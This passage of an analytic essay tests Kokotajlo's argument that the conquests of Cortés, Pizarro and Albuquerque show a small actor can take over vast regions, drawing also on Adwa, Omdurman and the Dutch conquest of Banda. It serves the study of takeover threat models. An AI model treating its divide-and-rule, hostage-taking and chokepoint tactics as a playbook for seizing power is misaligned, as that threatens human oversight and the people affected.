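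Fiji looks more like New Zealand. From 1808 a shipwrecked sailor, Charles Savage, fought with muskets for the small island state of Bau, which became the strongest in the group. But traders looking for sandalwood and sea cucumbers also sold guns to its rivals. Bau's later ruler Cakobau needed Tongan troops to win his most important battle, in 1855, and he handed Fiji over to Britain in 1874.

With so few cases, we can't separate the effects of controlling the ports from those of being able to govern, particularly since a working government makes ports easier to control. Tonga is the most useful of the three cases because Fīnau had the weapons and gunners but not lasting control.

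### Omdurman and Adwa

In the Pacific, both sides usually depended on foreigners for guns, but at Omdurman, in Sudan, one army came from an industrial country and its opponents relied on guns they could capture, smuggle or repair. On 2 September 1898, about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops under Herbert Kitchener faced around 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state, an Islamic government that had driven Egypt out of Sudan in the 1880s. Kitchener had modern rifles, machine guns, artillery and gunboats on the Nile. The Mahdists had thousands of rifles too, but many were old Egyptian ones in bad condition, with home-made ammunition.

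Kitchener's army lost about 48 killed and 380 wounded. The Mahdists lost roughly 11,000 killed and at least 13,000 wounded, more than 200 deaths for each one on Kitchener's side. Under Lanchester's square law, an army outnumbered two to one needs a fourfold advantage in quality to fight evenly, and Kitchener's advantage was far greater. The Mahdists increased their losses by charging across open ground in daylight, which made them easy targets for machine guns and artillery. Britain controlled Sudan, formally together with Egypt, until 1956.

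Ethiopia had once been nearly as badly outmatched. In 1868, 13,000 British and Indian troops attacked the fortress of Magdala, where Emperor Tewodros II had only about 4,000 men left after widespread rebellions. Two of the attackers and about 700 Ethiopians were killed. Tewodros had forced European craftsmen to cast cannon for him, but they could not give him an arms industry.

His successors bought weapons instead. Menelik II, who became emperor in 1889, obtained modern rifles and artillery from France, Russia and Italy, which were competing for influence in the region. Italy claimed that the treaty it had signed with him in 1889 made Ethiopia an Italian protectorate, and invaded when he rejected this claim.

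At Adwa, on 1 March 1896, between 14,500 and 17,800 troops on the Italian side met an Ethiopian army of 73,000 to 100,000. The Italian brigades lost touch with one another while advancing at night, and the Ethiopians overwhelmed them separately. About 6,000 on the Italian side died and nearly 3,900 became prisoners. Estimates of the Ethiopian dead run from 3,900 to 7,000. Ethiopia's weapons were probably no better than Italy's, but they were good enough that its numbers, at least four times Italy's, decided the battle.

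Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence later that year. Adwa didn't give Menelik control over Italy, which kept its colony in neighbouring Eritrea, but imported guns had removed the lead that might have let Italy dominate Ethiopia. The guns also helped him against peoples to the south who lacked his access to foreign sellers. But in December 1883, before he was emperor, the Arsi Oromo had defeated his army at Dodota, although it had French and British arms. He conquered them a few years later.

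The parity that Ethiopia had gained by importing guns lasted about 40 years. When Italy invaded again in 1935, other countries restricted arms sales to both sides, which hurt Ethiopia much more because it had no factories to make its own. At Amba Aradam in February 1936, 70,000 Italian troops had 280 field guns, 5,000 machine guns and 170 aircraft, against 80,000 Ethiopians with 18 field guns and 400 machine guns. Italy had about 800 casualties, while 6,000 Ethiopians died and 12,000 were wounded. The Italians entered the capital that May and stayed for five years, until British and Ethiopian forces drove them out.

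## Small forces with many allies: Mexico and Peru

The Spaniards who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires, the two largest states in the Americas, started with about 500 men in Mexico and 168 in Peru, far fewer than the 26,000 soldiers Kitchener took to Omdurman. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argued from these conquests that a small group with a fairly small advantage can take over a region thousands of times its size. How well the conquests support his argument depends on how much allies and disease contributed to them.

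### The fall of Tenochtitlan

In 1519 the Aztec empire was an alliance of three cities that collected tribute from several million people in central Mexico. The strongest was Tenochtitlan, the Mexica people's island capital, which had perhaps 200,000 inhabitants. The empire usually left local rulers in office if they paid, and it had never conquered Tlaxcala, a hostile state to the east.

Hernán Cortés landed on the coast that spring with his 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1994) reports that his licence allowed him to explore and take captives but not to conquer or settle. The Totonacs, who lived near the coast and resented the tribute, became his first allies, but the Tlaxcalans attacked him. HistoryNet, a history magazine site, argues that withdrawal was his best option but politically impossible. He had disobeyed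 the governor of Cuba, Diego Velázquez, and would probably have faced execution, and a show of weakness would have alienated the Totonacs. After several battles, the Tlaxcalans decided that the Spaniards would be more useful as allies.

Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, on 8 November 1519 with several thousand Tlaxcalan warriors. The emperor, Moctezuma, received him as a guest. Within about a week the Spaniards had taken Moctezuma hostage, and for the next few months they gave orders through him.

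In April 1520 a second Spanish force, about twice as large as the first, landed under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated Narváez and recruited his surviving men. While he was away, the men he had left in the capital massacred Mexica nobles at a festival, and the city revolted. Moctezuma died during the revolt, and accounts disagree about who killed him. On the night of 30 June the Spaniards and Tlaxcalans fought their way out along a causeway, and probably more than half of the Spaniards died.

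Cortés had now lost almost everything he had gained. The new Mexica ruler, Cuitlahuac, tried to unite the neighbouring states against the Spaniards. According to McCaa, the Tlaxcalan lord Maxixcatzin persuaded his people to stay loyal to Cortés. If Maxixcatzin had failed, a few hundred exhausted Spaniards would have been alone in the middle of Mexico.

Over the next ten months Cortés and the Tlaxcalans won over or defeated the surrounding towns one at a time. The lakeside city of Texcoco, a partner in the Aztec alliance, changed sides. Spanish carpenters built 13 small warships, which porters carried to the lake in pieces. When the siege of Tenochtitlan began in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards. Kokotajlo puts Cortés's indigenous allies at 80,000 to 200,000 and the defenders at 80,000 to 300,000. According to Kirkus Reviews, the historian Matthew Restall estimates that 200 indigenous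 soldiers fought against the Mexica for every Spaniard, and that the combined force was four to five times the size of the enemy's. The ships kept canoes from bringing in food, the besiegers cut the aqueduct, and Tenochtitlan fell on 13 August.

### Pizarro and the Inca civil war

The Inca empire stretched for about 3,500 kilometres along the Andes. After its emperor, Huayna Capac, died in the 1520s, his sons Atahualpa and Huascar fought over the succession. Atahualpa's side had just won when Francisco Pizarro marched inland in 1532 with 168 men, about 60 of them on horseback. Pizarro knew what Cortés had done in Mexico, but the Incas seem to have heard nothing about it.

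Atahualpa had camped near the town of Cajamarca with an army of tens of thousands, and he let the Spaniards come to him. On 16 November he entered the town square to meet them, with several thousand attendants who carried few or no weapons. The Spaniards had hidden in the buildings around the square. They fired their guns, charged on horseback, killed perhaps 2,000 people and captured Atahualpa, without losing a man. The army outside did not attack, probably because its commanders feared for his life.

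Pizarro governed through his prisoner, Atahualpa, for eight months. The Incas paid a ransom of roomfuls of gold and silver, and Atahualpa had Huascar killed, perhaps to stop the Spaniards from using him instead. Pizarro executed Atahualpa in July 1533 despite the ransom. Many of Huascar's supporters saw Pizarro as a liberator because of this and joined him. The Cañari and other peoples whom the Incas had conquered within the past few generations also joined him. In November the Spaniards and their allies entered Cuzco, the capital, where Pizarro recognised another of Huayna Capac's sons, Manco, as emperor.

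Manco escaped in 1536 and besieged Cuzco with an army that may have numbered 100,000. Fewer than 200 Spaniards defended the city with their indigenous auxiliaries. Manco's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements and were starting to learn Spanish methods. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck 2024), a review of eight recent books, mentions that Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. But Manco could not take Cuzco or Lima, and his followers drifted away. He withdrew to Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains to the north-west. He and his successors kept a small state there until 1572, when the Spanish viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, sent troops to capture its last ruler, Túpac Amaru, and had him executed.

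### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo finds it surprising that these conquests happened. The Spaniards had a tiny fraction of the region's resources, knew little about it beforehand and fought among themselves. Their technology was better, but in his view not overwhelmingly so. It predated the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions, gunpowder was in short supply, and local weapons could kill a man in armour.

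He tests whether equipment was enough by imagining that Cortés gave all of it to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it expertly and left. He doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, although they would have known the country much better than the Spaniards did. He guesses that they would have lacked the Spaniards' cunning in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The writer's other example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the same period without help from an epidemic.

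Kokotajlo was arguing against the view, which he attributed to Grace and Christiano, that an actor needs more power than everyone else combined before it can take over. He is right that neither Cortés nor Pizarro had that much power when he landed. Both recruited some of their potential enemies to fight the others, so they never had to face them all together. But, like his earlier reply about local help, this is about how an actor can gain control. The Spaniards may still have had only a small advantage at the start.

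He also understates how much the Spaniards' equipment helped them, at least when they fought in the open. The Aztecs and Incas had no horses, iron or steel, and no infantry trained to stop cavalry with long pikes. Small groups of Spanish horsemen routed armies of thousands. The advantage was much smaller on causeways and in mountain gorges, where the Spaniards suffered their worst defeats.

Another possible explanation for the thought experiment is that being outsiders may have helped the Spaniards, whether or not they were especially cunning. Five hundred well-armed Tlaxcalans would have given their neighbours good reason to fear a Tlaxcalan empire. A few hundred strangers with no territory in the region could have been useful to several enemies of the Mexica at once.

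### How much disease explains

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI forecasting, made a stronger version of SteveG's objection about disease. He argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases were the main reason the American empires fell. He pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had technology no better than that of the Aztecs or Incas. He thought the difference was that Africans were immune to the same diseases as Europeans.

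Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90%, the Spaniards would still have taken over a region 1,000 times their size, instead of 10,000 times. Barnett answered that losing nine people in ten weakens a society by more than the drop in numbers, because its chain of command collapses, nobody tends the crops, many survivors are sick or blind, and people who don't understand what is killing them may blame one another. Another commenter suggested that, on Barnett's view, losing 90% of the population might mean losing 99.9% or more of the society's power.

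Lanchester's equations give some support to each of them. If the defender loses 90% of its force, a small attacker needs only a tenth of the quality under the linear law, which matches Kokotajlo's assumption, and a hundredth under the square law, even with no breakdown in command. But 90% is too high for either war, because losses on that scale took most of a century.

*When half of the population died* (2004) puts the population of Mexico at 15 to 30 million in 1519 and two million in 1600. It attributes 60 to 70% of the deaths to a series of haemorrhagic fevers after the conquest. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) estimates that smallpox killed 5 to 8 million people in 1519–20, and that the epidemics beginning in 1545 and 1576 killed another 7 to 17 million. If Mexico had 25 million people in 1519, the smallpox epidemic killed between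 a fifth and a third of them.

Francis Brooks argues that the 1520 outbreak was mild and much like those in Europe at the time. McCaa examined Brooks's sources, along with many others in Spanish and Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica, and concluded that Brooks had misread them. McCaa favours a death rate well above the European one but below half.

The timing of the smallpox epidemic is a problem for both sides of the argument. Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala, captured Moctezuma and governed through him for months before Narváez's expedition brought smallpox to the mainland. But Cortés then lost Tenochtitlan, and he took it only after the epidemic had reached the city in September or October 1520. Smallpox killed Cuitlahuac, who had driven the Spaniards out, after he had ruled for only 80 days. McCaa explains that a new Mexica ruler would normally raid subject towns to establish his authority.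 Cuitlahuac's young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no chance to do this before Cortés began winning those towns over.

Smallpox also killed the Spaniards' allies, including Maxixcatzin, so it did little to change the balance of numbers. Suppose it killed a third of the Indigenous people on both sides and no Spaniards. If there were 200 allies for each Spaniard at the siege, there would have been 300 without the epidemic. The epidemic would have raised the Spaniards' share of their own army from about a third of 1% to half of 1%.

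The deaths of so many rulers at once probably mattered more. Cortés told the emperor Charles V that many lords were dying and that their people wanted him to choose the replacements. He had a motive for writing this, since he had been appointing rulers without permission. But if it is even partly true, the epidemic gave him a say in who governed towns he could not have controlled by force. Barnett therefore seems right that disease damaged the Aztecs' ability to act together, and it could do so without killing anywhere near 90% of them. Kokotajlo's best counterexample is the Black Death, which killed a comparable share of Europeans, yet small bands of adventurers did not take over their kingdoms. He admitted that he had not looked into this.

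In Peru the evidence for disease is much weaker. In the usual account, which PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* follows, smallpox spread ahead of the Spaniards and killed Huayna Capac, whose death led to the civil war. But *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) calls the documentary evidence for smallpox in the region before 1558 "thin and contradictory". Others have suggested that Huayna Capac died of bartonellosis, an infection native to the Andes. *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes* blames disease for the fall of the Incas, but by its own figures the population fell 17%, from about 10 million in 1532 to 8.3 million around 1550. These figures are rough and leave out anyone who died before 1532, but they suggest that most of the decline came after the conquest.

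Kokotajlo once added a caveat that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew it after reading several long histories. The caveat looks right for both wars, since Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war and Cortés found an empire full of resentful subjects. But as Kokotajlo said, it does not restrict his claim much, because civil wars and rebellions are common.

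### The allies' part

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall says that indigenous people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. Epidemic disease comes first in his list of five factors behind the conquest, according to SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides. He also names political rivalries and Spanish steel, according to ICT, a Native American news outlet. But he rejects the idea, close to Kokotajlo's explanation, that the Spaniards outwitted the Aztecs. In a later book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, he calls Cortés "a mediocre captain" and extremely lucky, according to HistoryNet.

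The massacre at Cholula illustrates the disagreement. On the way to Tenochtitlan, Cortés's army detoured to the city and killed many of its leaders. In the traditional version, which EBSCO repeats, Cortés had learned from his interpreter, Malintzin, that the Cholulans were preparing a trap. Restall argues that the Tlaxcalans chose the route and planned the massacre because Cholula had recently broken with them. If so, they were already using the Spaniards to settle their own quarrels.

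Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004) criticized Restall for sometimes attacking straw men, since few modern readers believe the cruder myths. His numbers are harder to dismiss. If the allies outnumbered the defenders of Tenochtitlan four to one and were equally good soldiers, they had four times the defenders' strength under the linear law and 16 times under the square law, enough on paper to win without the Spaniards.

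But the Tlaxcalans had been fighting the Mexica for decades, and no coalition of this size had formed before the Spaniards came. The Spaniards may have contributed most by giving the empire's enemies and unhappy subjects something to rally around. Their ships were probably essential too, because a huge army can't use its numbers on a few narrow causeways.

Allies mattered at a different stage in Peru. The Spaniards captured Atahualpa at Cajamarca by themselves, so it is the better example of what a few men could do. But they needed help to turn their hold on a hostage into control of a country. Dyck notes that thousands of Cañari warriors accompanied Sebastián de Belalcázar, one of Pizarro's captains, on his campaign in the north.

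The allies did not get rid of the Spaniards afterwards, although in August 1521 there were only about 1,000 Spaniards among as many as 200,000 armed allies. This was because the allies distrusted one another, and many had got what they wanted, an end to Mexica rule. More Spaniards also kept arriving, and nobody in Mexico could reach Spain to stop them. Some allies did turn on the Spaniards later. The Kaqchikel Maya, who had helped them in Guatemala, rebelled twice.

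Kokotajlo tentatively suggested that disease may have helped the Spaniards betray their allies and dominate the region after Tenochtitlan fell. The dates of the later epidemics fit this idea, but Spanish rule may also have contributed to the deaths. Jones, a historian of medicine, warns that simple claims of "no immunity" leave out several possible causes, including the malnutrition, exhaustion and stress that colonisation brought.

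### The captains and the Crown

Neither captain kept control of what he had won. Charles V made Cortés governor of the new colony of New Spain in 1522, but royal officials replaced him in 1526 and a viceroy arrived in 1535. Cortés kept a title and large estates. Pizarro fell out with his partner, Diego de Almagro, and Pizarro's brother Hernando had Almagro executed in 1538. Almagro's supporters killed Pizarro in Lima in 1541.

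Another brother, Gonzalo Pizarro, tried to hold Peru against the king. In 1544 he led a revolt of settlers against new laws that limited their power over indigenous workers, and his army killed the viceroy in 1546. The Crown sent a priest, Pedro de la Gasca, with almost no troops but with authority to pardon rebels and suspend the laws. The settlers' property and titles were worth much more with royal approval, and so many of Gonzalo's soldiers deserted that there was little fighting in his last battle, in 1548. La Gasca had him executed.

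Dyck reports Restall's view that the conquistadors were free agents who only later became royal soldiers, so it makes sense to judge the captains and the Crown separately.

| Test | Cortés and Pizarro | The Spanish Crown |
|---|---|---|
| One actor | Cortés passes; Pizarro is doubtful, since he and Almagro were rivals | Passes, although orders took months to arrive |
| Real boundary | Passes if the domain is the empire each man invaded | Passes for the same two empires |
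| Superior to all rivals combined | Fails | Fails at first, probably passes by 1572 |
| Lasts 25 years | Fails: about five years for Cortés and eight for Pizarro | Passes: until 1821 in Mexico and 1824 in Peru |

Mexico and Peru pass the boundary test only if the regions are the Aztec and Inca empires as they stood when the Spaniards arrived. "Spanish America" would fail it, because Spanish victories determined its borders. Even the Aztec empire had an awkward boundary, since its territory surrounded independent Tlaxcala.

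The judgement on the Crown's superiority applies to the later sixteenth century. In 1521 the Crown had little in Mexico except a claim, and it could not have defeated the indigenous peoples of either empire if they had united. By 1572 it had viceroys, courts, ports and a growing settler population, while epidemics had killed a large share of the people who might have fought it. Even then, it never had to face all the indigenous peoples together. In 1780 Túpac Amaru II, who claimed descent from the last Inca ruler, began a huge rebellion in Peru, and indigenous nobles who sided with the Crown helped to defeat it.

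## Control of sea routes and spice islands: the Portuguese and the Dutch

Afonso de Albuquerque, the third conqueror in Kokotajlo's argument, wanted to hold the few ports that commanded the trade of the Indian Ocean, not to rule an empire. Ships carrying spices towards Europe entered either the Persian Gulf, past the island of Hormuz, or the Red Sea, past the port of Aden. Ships sailing between India and China mostly used the strait beside Malacca, in what is now Malaysia, and often waited there for the monsoon winds to change. Portugal had little more than a million people and could not have governed India, Persia or China, but whoever held all three places could tax or stop much of Asia's long-distance trade without governing those countries.

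A century later the Dutch East India Company tried the same thing on a much smaller scale. It conquered the tiny group of islands that grew the world's nutmeg, and for about 150 years it controlled the nutmeg trade more completely than Portugal had ever controlled the pepper trade.

### Ships with guns

Vasco da Gama sailed around Africa to India in 1498 and reported that merchant ships in the Indian Ocean were unarmed. AramcoWorld, a magazine about the Arab and Muslim worlds, contrasts this with the Mediterranean, where traders had long fought over routes and the great Venetian galleys already carried cannon. The Portuguese crown heavily armed its next fleet, which had 13 ships.

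The political scientist J. C. Sharman, in *Gunboat Diplomacy*, attributes European victories at sea to the Europeans' ships. These carried cannon that could sink an enemy vessel, whereas Asian ships carried smaller guns meant for killing people. Those guns rarely did much damage to European hulls, which were strong enough for the North Atlantic. European ships could also sail closer to the wind, which often let their captains choose when to fight. The Portuguese kept their distance and holed enemy ships at the waterline before the enemy could board.

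The Portuguese won even against an alliance. In 1509, off Diu in north-western India, about 18 Portuguese ships destroyed a larger fleet from Egypt, Gujarat and Calicut, who had combined to drive the Portuguese out.

The advantage shrank close to shore and in rivers, where Sharman finds that Asian and African forces beat Europeans fairly regularly. Chinese coastal fleets drove the Portuguese away in 1521 and 1522. Portugal later gained a base in China, at Macao, through bribery and negotiation, according to the textbook chapter *A Portuguese Empire of Commerce*.

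### Goa, Malacca, Aden and Hormuz

Albuquerque helped the Portuguese king draw up his plan in 1506. Kokotajlo notes that Albuquerque usually had only about a thousand European soldiers, and that in several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did.

He took Goa, on the west coast of India, early in 1510 with the help of a local privateer, Timoji. The sultan of Bijapur, who ruled the city, drove him out within months, but he retook it in November and it became the Portuguese headquarters. In 1511 he captured Malacca with about 1,200 men. Chinese merchants who had quarrelled with its sultan lent him boats for the landing.

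In March 1513 Albuquerque attacked Aden with about 1,700 Portuguese and several hundred Indian soldiers. The scaling ladders broke because too many men crowded on to them, which stranded those who had already climbed the wall. He had to withdraw, and the Ottoman Empire took the port in 1538. Albuquerque had more success at Hormuz. He had forced its king to pay tribute in 1507 but could not hold the place until he returned with a larger fleet in 1515, a few months before he died.

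Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but Albuquerque failed to take Aden that year, and Scroll.in, an Indian news site, dates the capture of Hormuz to 1515. The Portuguese kept adding bases and had about fifty by the 1560s. But without Aden, they could close the Red Sea only by keeping ships at its mouth, far from Goa.

### The cartaz

Portugal had too few ships to watch every coast, so it made merchants buy a pass, the cartaz. The Portuguese could plunder, seize or sink any ship they caught without one. Far Outliers (2025), a blog, describes passes stamped with the image of the Virgin Mary and Jesus. In time, ships with a pass also had to trade at Portuguese-controlled ports and pay substantial duties. The system let Portugal use a few warships and forts to tax trade that it did not carry itself.

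Sharman agrees with the historian M. N. Pearson that the cartaz system was a protection racket, because the Portuguese created the danger and then charged merchants for safety from it. The system was only ever partly effective, since the ocean was huge and the Portuguese were few. Singh (2017), in *Indian ports and European powers*, also concludes that the cartaz was never an absolute weapon and that Europeans did not completely dominate the ocean. Merchants whose usual route ran past a Portuguese fort had little choice but to pay, though those who could use another route might risk not paying.

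### How much of the pepper trade Portugal took

At first, the new route around Africa looked like a disaster for Venice, which had bought its spices in Egypt and Syria. Da Gama's second voyage brought home 1,700 tons of spices in 1503, about as much as Venice had been importing in a year (O'Rourke and Williamson 2005, *Did Vasco da Gama Matter for European Markets?*).

Pepper was by far the largest part of this trade. *The Carreira da Índia and the struggle for supremacy* (Teles e Cunha, 2021) compares estimates of the pepper that reached Lisbon with European consumption, which stayed at about 28,000 to 30,000 quintals a year (a quintal was about 51 kilograms). In the 1510s Lisbon received nearly 30,000 quintals a year, in theory enough for the whole continent. The later figures imply the following shares of European consumption.

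| Period | Pepper reaching Lisbon (quintals a year) | Share of European consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1530s and 1540s | 24,000 | 80–86% |
| 1550s and 1560s | 17,100 | 57–61% |
| 1570s | 19,500 | 65–70% |
| 1580s | 20,800 | 69–74% |
| 1590s | 9,300 | 31–33% |
| 1610s | 8,290 | 28–30% |

Until about 1600 most of the remainder came through the Levant. After that, Dutch and English ships brought more and more of it around Africa.

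These shares are rough, because nobody recorded how much Levantine pepper went on to Europe. In 1566 the Portuguese viceroy estimated that 20,000 to 25,000 quintals were going through the Red Sea, about twice what he was sending to Lisbon. Teles e Cunha thinks the Ottoman Empire may have kept half of the spices that arrived this way. Historians still disagree about which route carried more in particular decades, but even the estimates that favour Portugal give its rivals about two-fifths of the market in the 1550s and 1560s.

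Much of the pepper that escaped Portuguese control came from Sumatra, where farmers planted far more of it during the century. The sultan of Aceh, at the island's northern end, made pepper a royal monopoly and used the income to attack his neighbours, including Portuguese Malacca. His ships sailed to the Red Sea by way of the Maldives, well away from most Portuguese forts. The Portuguese crown weakened its own position by paying low prices in Asia, which gave growers and merchants good reason to sell elsewhere.

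The Portuguese did not always close the ports they held. Trade along the route from the Persian Gulf to Beirut continued largely undisturbed for decades after Albuquerque took Hormuz. The Portuguese earned customs duties there, so they had an interest in letting the trade continue.

The collapse of the 1590s had more to do with Portugal's own shipping. Of the 36 ships that left Asia for Lisbon in that decade, only 21 arrived, and by 1593 the international investors who had financed the pepper contracts were bankrupt.

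Prices also suggest that Portugal had limited control. O'Rourke and Williamson found that after 1503 the inflation-adjusted price of pepper fell in every European market they studied, by about 0.9% a year on average. Cheaper transport must have caused some of this fall, and would have lowered prices even under a monopoly. But if the Portuguese had been the only sellers, they could have kept more of the saving.

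Europe also used only about a fifth of Asia's pepper around 1515, so even a complete monopoly on supplying Europe would have left most of the pepper trade to others.

### Conquest or tolerance?

Albuquerque is a useful case for Kokotajlo's argument about small forces because his enemies also had gunpowder. Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak* (2019), however, argues that before the Industrial Revolution Europeans had no general military advantage over the large Asian states and lasted in Asia by not provoking them. His article *Myths of military revolution* likewise attributes European expansion to local allies and, above all, to deference towards powerful states.

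In his view, Europeans gained the eastern seas largely by default. China had sent fleets with as many as 26,000 soldiers and sailors to East Africa and Arabia in the early fifteenth century, then lost interest. Japan moved well over 100,000 troops to Korea in the 1590s. The Mughal emperors, who ruled most of India by the late sixteenth century, found it cheaper to pay Europeans off than to build a navy. One ruler in Sri Lanka was content for the Christians to be lords of the sea as long as he was lord of the land. *A Portuguese Empire of Commerce* adds that the ports Portugal took by force belonged to small, weak states.

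"By default" slightly understates what the Portuguese achieved, because several states tried to expel them and failed. The Portuguese beat an alliance at Diu in 1509. In 1570 and 1571 Bijapur, Ahmadnagar and Calicut attacked them together, and Goa survived a siege of many months. Sharman himself accepts that European ships consistently beat much larger Asian fleets.

But none of the strongest land powers joined either alliance, and when such a power did attack a Portuguese base, the Portuguese usually lost it. In 1622 the shah of Persia took Hormuz with his own soldiers and ships borrowed from the English East India Company. Ten years later a Mughal army captured the Portuguese settlement at Hooghly, in Bengal. Sharman therefore better explains why the network lasted. Kokotajlo is right that a few thousand men gained remarkable power, but it was power over shipping, and they mostly did not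 control the people who grew the spices or ruled the coasts.

### The conquest of the Banda Islands

The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, belonged to private shareholders, but its charter let it make treaties, build forts and appoint its own armed forces. It could also ignore Dutch foreign policy when that suited it, because an exchange of letters between the Netherlands and the company's Asian headquarters at Batavia (now Jakarta) took almost two years. Jan Pieterszoon Coen, who later ran its operations in Asia, told its directors in 1614 that "we cannot carry on trade without war nor war without trade". The company copied the Portuguese system of passes and took many of Portugal's ports, including Malacca in 1641.

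Nutmeg gave the company an opportunity that pepper did not, because almost the entire world supply came from the Banda Islands in eastern Indonesia, the largest of which is only about 12 kilometres long. The islands also supplied almost all the world's mace, another valuable spice, which is the red covering around the nutmeg seed inside the fruit. The roughly 15,000 islanders had no king, and groups of leading men, the *orang kaya*, managed the trade. The islands did not produce enough food, so the Bandanese exchanged nutmeg for rice, sago and cloth.

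From 1602 the Dutch persuaded some of these leaders to sign contracts promising to sell only to them. The Bandanese kept selling to Javanese, Malay and English traders, who paid more or brought goods the islanders needed. In 1609 the Bandanese killed a Dutch admiral and several dozen of his men. English traders later fortified the small outlying island of Run.

Early in 1621 Coen arrived with about 1,600 Dutch soldiers, Javanese convicts and Japanese mercenaries. They overran the largest island within days. Coen then accused the leaders of plotting against him, and in May the mercenaries beheaded more than 40 of them. Dutch troops burned villages and cut off food to people who had fled into the hills, and many of them starved. The company shipped about 800 captives to Batavia. Others escaped to nearby islands, and perhaps 1,000 Bandanese remained. Sharman describes the violence as genocidal.

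The English did little to stop this. Under a treaty of 1619 the two companies were supposed to be partners, and the English had only a handful of people in the islands.

### Keeping nutmeg scarce

The company divided the land into 68 plantations and gave them to Dutch settlers, who worked them with enslaved people from elsewhere in Asia. Some of the surviving Bandanese had to teach the newcomers how to grow nutmeg. The settlers could sell only to the company, at a price it fixed, and they depended on it for rice and for more enslaved workers.

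The company also had to stop anyone from growing nutmeg elsewhere. It cut down the trees on Run, which was hard to guard, and England gave up its claim to the island in 1667. Workers dipped nutmegs in lime before export, partly to stop them from sprouting, and smugglers risked execution. Fruit-eating pigeons carried seeds to other islands, so the company sent parties there to find and destroy wild trees.

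The company was almost the only seller of nutmeg, so it could decide how much reached the market. It held prices fairly steady for long periods and destroyed what it could not sell at those prices. In 1735 it reportedly burned more than 500 tonnes in Amsterdam. It also kept its prices high in Asia so that rivals couldn't buy nutmeg there and undercut the company in Europe.

If an often-repeated figure is right, nutmeg sold in Amsterdam for 122 times what the company paid the planters. The company's profit was much smaller than this markup suggests, because it also had to pay for ships, garrisons and patrols, and it burned part of the crop.

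The monopoly began to fail when people grew nutmeg trees elsewhere. Pierre Poivre, a French official on Mauritius, organised voyages that brought back seedlings in 1770 from islands north of Banda that the Dutch did not fully control. His trees did poorly at first and made little difference to the market. The British did more damage when they occupied Banda in 1796, after France had overrun the Netherlands, and sent tens of thousands of seedlings to Penang and other colonies. The Dutch recovered the islands in 1803, lost them again in 1810 and got them back in 1817, but by then they could not restore the monopoly. Grenada, in the Caribbean, later became a major producer.

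### Why the smaller domain was easier to hold

The Dutch company was better financed and more ruthless than the Portuguese crown, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the company never controlled pepper, which grew along the Indian coast and across Sumatra and Java. Teles e Cunha describes how the Dutch and English companies brought so much pepper to Europe in the 1620s that they drove the price down.

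Pearson, whom O'Rourke and Williamson cite, thought the finer spices were easier to control because they grew in such small areas. The historian Vitorino Magalhães Godinho thought they were harder to control because they were worth more for their weight and so easier to smuggle. Both points are reasonable. Godinho's applies to the Portuguese, who tried to catch spices in transit. The Dutch controlled the trees, and smuggled nutmegs threatened that control only if somebody could plant them.

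Banda's small population also mattered. Coen had around 2,000 men, and a population of 15,000 might have included 3,000 or 4,000 who could fight. The Portuguese would have been far more heavily outnumbered against the Mughals. Because the Bandanese imported their food, the Dutch could also starve them with a naval blockade, which would not have worked against a large farming country. The Bandanese also had no stronger state on land to defend them.

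The Portuguese needed Asian merchants to keep trading because they taxed that trade. If the Portuguese charged too much or seized too many ships, merchants traded elsewhere. In Banda, the Dutch had killed or removed most of the producers and replaced them with dependent planters, so very few people there could sell to a rival.

| Test | Portugal in the Indian Ocean | The Dutch company in nutmeg |
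|---|---|---|
| One actor | Passes, although officials often traded for themselves | Passes |
| Real boundary | Passes if the domain is the sea; the land powers are then outside it | Passes: nutmeg grew almost nowhere else |
| Superior to all rivals combined | Fails: strongest in battles at sea, but could not close the Red Sea | Passes in the islands from 1621 |
| Lasts 25 years | The main ports pass; full control of trade never began | Passes: about 150 years |

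Portugal has a weaker claim to a decisive strategic advantage if the domain includes the coasts as well as the water, because the Mughals, Persians and Ottomans then count as rivals. The Dutch meet the standard more clearly than any actor discussed so far, including Kamehameha, but their domain was small. Around 1515, nutmeg made up only 11 to 13% of Asia's spice output by weight.

They also depended on stronger navies staying away. In August 1810 a British captain, Christopher Cole, landed at night with fewer than 200 men and captured the main Dutch fort in the Banda Islands. The much larger garrison surrendered the next day.

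## Conquest that pays for more conquest: Qin and the East India Company

Nutmeg was profitable for the Dutch company, but the Banda Islands were too small to pay for the conquest of anywhere much larger. A state that takes a rich farming province with millions of taxpayers can use its taxes and recruits to take the next one, so a modest advantage can grow with every war. This works only if each province brings in more than it costs to seize and hold, and if the rivals stay divided, because for a long time they are stronger together than the conqueror.

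Qin, one of seven large states in ancient China, conquered the other six in this way by 221 BCE. Two thousand years later the English East India Company, a trading firm based in London, used taxes from Bengal to gain control of almost all of India. Both started out weaker than several of their neighbours.

### Shang Yang's reforms in Qin

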